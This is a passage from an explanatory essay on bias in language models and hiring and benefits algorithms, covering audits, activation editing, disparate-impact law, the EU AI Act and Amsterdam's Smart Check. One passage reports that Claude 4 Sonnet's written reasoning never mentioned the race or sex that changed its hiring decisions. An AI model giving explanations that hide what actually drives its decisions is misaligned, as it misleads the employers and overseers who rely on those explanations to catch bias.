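Bai and colleagues tested whether their models' associations affected decisions. In one task, a model wrote short profiles of Ben and Julia, then decided who should lead a management workshop and who a wedding workshop. The eight models' decisions tended to follow stereotypes, but less strongly than their word associations did. For GPT-4, an increase of 1 in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7.

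This link may be partly a product of the experiment. The researchers had GPT-4 do both tasks in one prompt, so its own list of stereotyped word pairs was part of the input for the decision. They also designed each decision to match a particular association.

When the researchers asked about one person at a time, GPT-4 agreed 91% of the time that a female student should study science, and 100% of the time that she should study humanities. The gap was much wider when it had to divide the two subjects between a man and a woman.

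An organization that uses a language model can reduce the effect of the model's prejudices by choosing what to ask it. If a benefits office asks which of two claimants' letters sounds more honest, the answer may depend on dialect or on the names. If it asks whether a letter states the dates on which the claimant worked, the model's associations are the same, but there is much less room for them to affect the answer, and an official can check it.

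### Hiring audits

The standard test for discrimination in hiring is to send out applications that are identical except for the name. In an American experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered about 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés. Applicants with typically white names were 50% more likely to be invited to an interview than those with typically Black names.

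In an early audit from 2023, Alex Tamkin and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that telling a language model not to discriminate largely removed the gaps between groups. Karvonen, an independent researcher, and Marks, who works at Anthropic, confirmed this for simple prompts in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), but found that the instruction stopped working when the prompts became more realistic.

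The researchers added details such as a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points in the share of candidates they would interview, despite instructions not to discriminate. Gaps reached about 12 points when averaged over four anti-discrimination instructions, and 15 points with some individual instructions. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gaps persisted when the researchers deleted everything about diversity from Meta's description.

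Asking for a brief explanation before each decision removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In 63 cases where changing the candidate's apparent race or sex changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, the model's written reasoning never mentioned either, so an employer would not have noticed the bias by reading it.

Törnberg found a similar reversal for names. All 19 models were more likely to call someone hireable if a biographical text contained a Black name instead of a white one, by an average of 3 points. The difference was 8 points for Arab names. But Black names also made the models 6 points less likely to call someone self-disciplined, and the dialect results showed a strong effect in the opposite direction from the hireability results.

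On this evidence, the gap has reversed for names in hiring judgements and persists for dialect. Törnberg suggests that developers overcorrected the bias that auditors can detect most easily, though he had no direct evidence about how they trained the models. The reversal may depend on the task. In the study by Bai and colleagues, GPT-4 had to divide two jobs between a Black and a white candidate, and tended to recommend the white candidate as the executive and the Black candidate as the secretary. Törnberg ran his tests between January and March 2026 on models released in 2024 and 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

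A preference for Black and female applicants is the opposite of the prejudice that Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers, so it is evidence against the idea that a model must reproduce the prejudices in its training text. It doesn't show that the model is fair, because a model that rejects a white man because of his name treats him worse because of a protected characteristic. Resnik compares reducing bias in a language model to squeezing a balloon, which then bulges somewhere else, and the results for names and dialect fit that comparison.

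### Editing a model's internal representation

Karvonen and Marks also changed the models themselves. As a language model reads a text, it converts each word into a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for the part of those numbers that changed with a person's race or sex:

1. They gave the model texts about people from two groups, such as Black and white people, and averaged the numbers for each group.
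2. They took the difference between the two averages as a direction, and adjusted its scale.
3. They found the midpoint between the groups along that direction.
4. Whenever the model read a résumé, they moved its numbers to the midpoint:

new numbers = old numbers − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

Suppose texts about white people average +2 along the direction and texts about Black people average −2. The midpoint is 0, so every résumé gets a 0 there. Information the model stores in other directions, such as the candidate's experience, stays the same.

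The researchers applied this method to four models whose internal numbers can be inspected. It reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It worked even when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

The drawback was small partly because the audit paired résumés with the same qualifications, so race carried no information about who deserved an interview. Parikh and colleagues found that hiding group membership can increase errors when the groups' base rates differ, and an audit with matched résumés can't detect that problem.

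This experiment gives some of the evidence Resnik asks for, because it concerns a model's internal workings as well as its answers. It supports part of his third premise, since the training had not marked race as something to ignore in hiring and people had to decide that. But once they had, they could apply the rule without rebuilding the model or removing its knowledge of race and gender. Karvonen and Marks say that an edited model might still associate nurses with caregiving while its interview decisions no longer depend on the candidate's sex.

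The method corrects bias only for characteristics that someone thinks to look for. Karvonen and Marks tested two races and two sexes, but not age or disability. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* also proposes adjusting models' internal numbers, but to reduce dialect bias.

### Harm in practice, and the comparison with people

Resnik also prints the objection that there is little evidence of language models' biases harming anyone. He was surprised to find this largely true. After searching the literature and asking experts, he found hardly any systematic studies of actual harm, because researchers had nearly always asked models to make hypothetical decisions. The hiring audits have the same limitation, since no real applicant gained or lost an interview.

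Resnik answers that possible harm is enough to justify caution. A worrying laboratory result can delay a new drug, and American shops don't sell toaster ovens without a safety test. This argument gives employers a good reason to test a model before using it, but it doesn't help show that harm is inevitable. That would require evidence about how people use the models and what safeguards they have.

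The last objection is that people are biased too. Resnik replies that a model's bias results from its design, which developers can change. He adds that people have long experience of human prejudice and have learned to anticipate it. Many Black American parents, for example, teach their children what to expect from the police. Nobody has comparable experience with language models. In the hiring audits, a company description changed the results, which supports his point that the models' biases are hard to predict.

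These replies are reasons to be careful with language models, but an employer still has to choose between a model and a human recruiter who may be worse. The published figures don't settle that choice, because Bertrand and Mullainathan reported a 50% difference in the chance of an interview, while Karvonen and Marks reported gaps in percentage points, in the opposite direction and for different jobs.

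Caliskan-Islam and colleagues saw both a danger and an advantage in using machines. Developers often stop a system from learning once they release it, so a prejudice could persist for years without anyone re-examining it. But if a system is open to inspection, people can see its errors. An auditor can give a model the same résumé a thousand times under different names, which would be impossible with a human recruiter.

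## What the law asks when a disparity cannot be removed

Roman law recognized that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. A developer might use this principle to defend a model by arguing that no one can have a duty to remove a disparity between groups if removing it is impossible.

The defence would work against a law that required a score to satisfy every fairness measure at once. Such a law would be unreasonable, because no imperfect score can do that when base rates differ. Discrimination law instead requires the benefits office not to put group B at a disadvantage without adequate justification. The office can always comply with that, if necessary by giving up the model, so being unable to remove the disparity doesn't by itself entitle the office to use the model.

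Whether a disparity is unavoidable also depends on what the office treats as fixed. If it keeps its present model and threshold, a false positive rate of 15% in group B may follow from arithmetic. A different model might lower that rate, sending reminders instead of opening investigations would make each false positive less harmful, and a lottery would give both groups the same rate on average.

### Necessity and proportionality

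Under the European Union's racial equality directive of 2000, a neutral rule that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim by means that are "appropriate and necessary". Means are appropriate if they help to achieve the aim, and necessary if no less harmful means would achieve it. Even then, a court considers whether the harm is excessive compared with the benefit.

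The EU's Court of Justice applied this test in 2015 to electricity meters in Dupnitsa, Bulgaria. In a mainly Roma district, the power company had put the meters six or seven metres above the ground to prevent tampering, which made them hard for residents to read. Elsewhere the company put meters within reach. The Court told the Bulgarian judges to find out whether the company could prevent tampering in a less harmful way. Even if it couldn't, the practice would be unlawful if the disadvantage to the residents was out of proportion to the company's aims.

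The office's present model isn't necessary if another model would find as many overpayments with less harm to group B. Even if no such model exists, the office must still show that recovering the money justifies the harm an investigation does to people it paid correctly.

### The American search for an alternative

American law calls indirect discrimination "disparate impact". *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-step test that is broadly similar for jobs, housing and credit. A rejected applicant first shows that a practice has a disparate impact on a disadvantaged group. The company can then defend the practice by showing a legitimate business justification. Even if the company succeeds, the applicant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that serves the same purpose.

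Courts have disagreed about who must look for the alternative. The Supreme Court created the doctrine in 1971, and some lower courts soon required employers to prove that no acceptable alternative existed. In 1975 the Supreme Court said the complaining party could look for one. On 5 June 1989 it made that task much harder, and in 1991 Congress responded by restoring the law on alternatives as it had stood on 4 June 1989. According to Black and colleagues, the law was not clear on that date either.

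The law is also unclear about how good the alternative must be. Some courts require it to be equally effective, while some agencies have accepted a comparable one. Cost matters but doesn't always decide the case. When the US consumer finance regulator took action against the lending arms of Honda and Toyota over car dealers' interest mark-ups, it named three alternative policies, all of which would have reduced the lenders' revenue.

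### Equally accurate models with different disparities

An alternative used to be hard to find because a company might have only one plausible test or hiring rule. Machine learning changes this. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) credits Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) with the definition of model multiplicity: several models can be equally accurate at a task and still differ internally. They may also make different predictions about the same people. The benefits office, for example, might have a choice of three models:

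| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions among 10,000 claimants | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| People investigated | 1,440 | 1,440 | 1,500 |
| Overpayments found | 720 | 720 | 750 |
| Share of group A investigated | 12% | 13% | 15% |
| Share of group B investigated | 24% | 20% | 15% |
| Correctly paid people investigated, group A | 480 | 560 | 600 |
| Correctly paid people investigated, group B | 240 | 160 | 150 |
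| Overpayments missed in group B | 160 | 160 | 250 |

All three models classify 88% of claimants correctly. If the office uses Model 1, it can't justify the gap of 12 percentage points by citing accuracy, because Model 2 is just as accurate and has a gap of 7 points. Model 3 has no gap, but it misses most of group B's overpayments. That might not matter to an office that only wants its money back, but it would matter to one that uses investigations to find people who need help.

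Switching from Model 1 to Model 2 leaves the office no worse off, but it means investigating 80 fewer correctly paid people in group B and 80 more in group A. Whether Model 2 counts as a less discriminatory alternative depends on the definition. Black and colleagues compare overall performance and selection rates, and Model 2 qualifies by that standard. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), which proposes a statistical test for whether any alternative exists, requires the alternative to be at least as accurate for each group separately. Model 2 fails this stricter standard because it makes 880 errors about group A, while Model 1 makes 800.

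Black and colleagues argue that companies should have a legal duty to make a reasonable search for such models before using one that has a disparate impact. Developers already try many combinations of inputs and settings to find an accurate model, so comparing the disparities as well would add little work. A rejected applicant usually lacks the data, money and expertise to do this search. Developers can also try predicting a different outcome. In research on American tax audits, models that predicted how much money an audit would recover had less disparate impact than models that predicted only whether there was fraud, and the researchers didn't need to collect new data.

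Black and colleagues' best real example is Upstart, a company whose models assess loan applicants. Upstart voluntarily let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found that the model approved significantly fewer Black applicants than white ones, then looked for alternatives by testing every subset of the model's inputs and various settings. It treated an alternative as equally good if its performance fell within the margin of uncertainty of Upstart's own measure, and by that standard found several with smaller disparities. Upstart replied that the monitor's approach would make its models unacceptably less accurate, and declined to adopt it. The process took most of two years, and Upstart had replaced the original model before the monitor could recommend an alternative.

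The case shows that alternatives can exist in a commercial setting. It also shows that the meaning of "equally accurate" is open to dispute, since a company can set its margin so narrowly that no alternative qualifies. Black and colleagues want courts to make companies justify that margin too.

### How far a search can go

A company might object that some trade-off between accuracy and equality is inevitable. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculated when this is true. They score a model's usefulness as

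utility = share of true cases found − λ × false positive rate

where λ (lambda) sets how heavily false positives count. A perfect model for the benefits office would have a utility of 1. It would flag 20% of group B and 10% of group A, because those are the base rates. With λ = 1, the cheapest way to equalize these selection rates is to flag another 800 people in group A who were paid correctly. This raises the overall false positive rate to 800/8,800, or 9%, and reduces the utility to 0.91.

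For any model with a utility of 0.91 or less, there is therefore another model that is at least as useful and selects the same share of each group. Model 1 finds 60% of overpayments and has a false positive rate of 8%, so its utility is 0.52. The trade-off becomes inevitable only for models far more accurate than this one. However, the calculation assumes that whoever chooses whom to flag already knows who was overpaid. As Laufer and colleagues point out, it shows that a better selection could exist, but not that a developer can find one with the available data.

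They also show that, even with complete information about the population, deciding whether a less discriminatory model exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. But they prove that a fast method can get as close as one likes to the smallest possible disparity. A company can therefore reasonably say that it can't find the very best model, but this doesn't excuse it from looking for a much better one. The proof for the fast method also assumes complete information, which a real developer doesn't have.

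Opponents of a model can exploit hindsight. Suppose a rejected applicant's expert proposes approving everyone in the lender's old files who repaid, and everyone who has applied since. This rule is perfectly accurate on the old files and has no disparity among the new applicants, but it is useless to the lender. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court must look beyond an alternative's results on existing data and ask whether one could reasonably expect it to perform as well on future applicants, which requires both measurement and judgement.

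Laufer and colleagues retrained models on random resamples of the Adult census data. From each batch of 100 models, they picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates between groups on a separate set of records. On fresh test data, the chosen random forest had a gap about 1 percentage point smaller than the batch's average and slightly higher utility. The gap was 4.5 points smaller for decision trees and 1.7 points smaller for a simpler weighted-sum model, but the weighted-sum model's utility fell significantly. On a small set of German credit records, where the original gap was tiny, this selection made no significant difference.

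These gains are modest, and *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) observes that the case for a duty to search depends on how much disparity a search can remove compared with an arbitrary choice of model. But random retraining is one of the simplest ways to search. Changing the inputs or the predicted outcome, as Black and colleagues recommend, may reduce the disparity more.

The experiments also showed that people who search honestly often reject the model that later turns out best. The random forest that the researchers chose had the smallest gap on the test data only 37% of the time. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against punishing companies for having considered and rejected a less discriminatory model. Black and colleagues think that such a rejection might be evidence against the company. Both positions make sense if courts look at what the company knew when it chose and require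 it to explain rejecting a model only if that model looked better at the time.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates developers before anyone complains of discrimination. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including those public authorities use to decide who is entitled to essential benefits or to reclaim those benefits. Article 10 covers the data developers use to train and test these systems. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the wording with the EU's July 2026 amendments.

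Paragraph 3 is about sample bias. Data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. They must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people the system will be used on. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 10* page omits the qualifications and says the data must be representative and free of errors. The qualifications matter because no developer could guarantee perfect data.

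Paragraph 2 requires developers to examine their data for biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", as in the feedback loop of predictive policing. They must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they find. They must also state what they assume the data measure, which would have been useful for the American hospital model that predicted patients' costs when the hospital wanted to know their needs.

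Article 10 therefore covers both main senses of "bias", and meeting one requirement doesn't satisfy the other, because a perfectly representative sample may still record the effects of past discrimination. But the article sets no limit on the size of a disparity, and it leaves existing discrimination law to determine when one is unlawful.

Article 9 of the Act also requires developers to eliminate or reduce the risks they have identified through design only "in as far as technically feasible", and to control the ones they can't eliminate. But someone must also judge the remaining risk acceptable, so proving that a disparity can't be reduced any further isn't enough to comply.

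To look for a disparity between ethnic groups, a developer usually needs to know people's ethnic origin, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive. Article 10 used to contain an exception for this purpose, which covered only developers of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organizations that use those systems, and to other AI systems. An organization may use sensitive data only if other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. It can't pass the data on, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias. For systems outside the high-risk rules, Article 4a permits such checks but doesn't require them.

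The July amendments also postponed the high-risk rules, as follows:

| Systems | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as benefits, hiring and credit | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems that public authorities already use | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other high-risk systems already on the market escape the rules unless their design changes significantly. The EU said it delayed the rules partly because technical standards were missing. Developers who follow an official standard can presume they comply with the corresponding part of the Act. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. Developers still have no agreed way to tell whether their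 data are "sufficiently representative".

Critics disagree about whether the rules are too weak or too strict. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic, because they postpone those demands without fixing them.

### The American turn against disparate-impact liability

US federal policy has moved in the opposite direction. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and give its enforcement low priority. According to the order, this liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption of unlawful discrimination" whenever groups have different outcomes, and therefore pressures employers to take race into account.

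The agencies then moved away from disparate impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, decided to close by the end of September 2025 all complaints that relied only on disparate impact. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule under which the federal law on credit discrimination would no longer cover disparate impact. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organizations that receive federal money. In 2024, Black and colleagues had urged the Commission and the Bureau to make clear that companies must search for less discriminatory models.

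Another December 2025 executive order applied the argument to AI. It criticized a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, saying the law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid different effects on protected groups. The order directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.

The argument is most convincing about predictions. If 20% of group B has really been overpaid, a model that has to report 10% gives officials false information. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* warns that when developers adjust a model to help one group, the size of the adjustment reflects their own assumptions and may introduce new bias. The pressure on employers is also real. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because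 hardly any Black candidates would have been promoted and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that by doing so the city had discriminated against the white and Hispanic firefighters who had passed.

Critics reply that disparate-impact law doesn't require false predictions. It lets a company keep a practice that causes a disparity if the company can justify the practice and nobody identifies a suitable alternative. If two models are equally accurate, choosing the one with the smaller disparity doesn't reduce accuracy. In the benefits office's table, Models 1 and 2 each make wrong predictions for 1,200 people, so Model 1 is no more accurate than Model 2, even though it makes more of its mistakes about group B.

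Cofone and Khern-am-nuai think a correction can bring a model closer to the truth, because the recorded outcome may itself be inaccurate. They also note that COMPAS is right only about 65% of the time, roughly as often as people with no expertise in criminal justice. At that accuracy, there should be many equally good ways to distribute the errors.

Opponents can answer that choosing a model because of its racial results is itself a racial decision. Black and colleagues reply that the developer is comparing whole models and doesn't decide any individual's case by race. The New Haven ruling partly supports them. The Supreme Court said that an employer may consider how to make a test fair to all races while designing it, but faulted the city for discarding the results after people had taken the exam. The ruling therefore favours searching for alternatives during development. It gives less support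 to techniques that force a model to select equal shares of each group, which Black and colleagues accept may raise legal problems.

The federal argument is therefore a sound objection to falsifying a well-measured risk, but it doesn't justify ignoring an equally accurate alternative. An executive order also can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate-impact liability for employment into law in 1991, so workers can still sue when federal agencies stop pursuing such claims. States also have their own laws. New Jersey issued guidance on algorithmic discrimination in January 2025, and Laufer and colleagues list it among official statements telling companies to search for less discriminatory alternatives.

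### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city of Amsterdam gave up a learned model after trying hard to make it fair. A joint investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* described the project in June 2025. The model, Smart Check, scored applications for welfare benefits and flagged some for investigation, a job caseworkers had been doing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more real problems and avoid discrimination.

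The developers trained the model on past investigations. They gave it 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out nationality, sex, age and obvious substitutes such as postcodes. In tests, the first version still wrongly flagged applicants with a foreign nationality more often than Dutch ones. The developers reweighted the training data to correct this, and the gap was much smaller in further tests.

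In a 2023 pilot, the city tested the corrected Smart Check model on real applications. The model was no better than the caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved investigation, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often than others. Reweighting had reduced a disparity in the old files, but that didn't guarantee equal errors among new applicants.

A council that represents benefit recipients had objected to scoring applicants, whatever the error rates. The city ended the project in November 2023 because the pilot had not met its aims, and left the decisions to its caseworkers. The caseworkers may also be biased, so stopping the model didn't prove that the old process was fair. But since Smart Check performed no better than they did, the city would have struggled to argue that the model's unequal errors were necessary.
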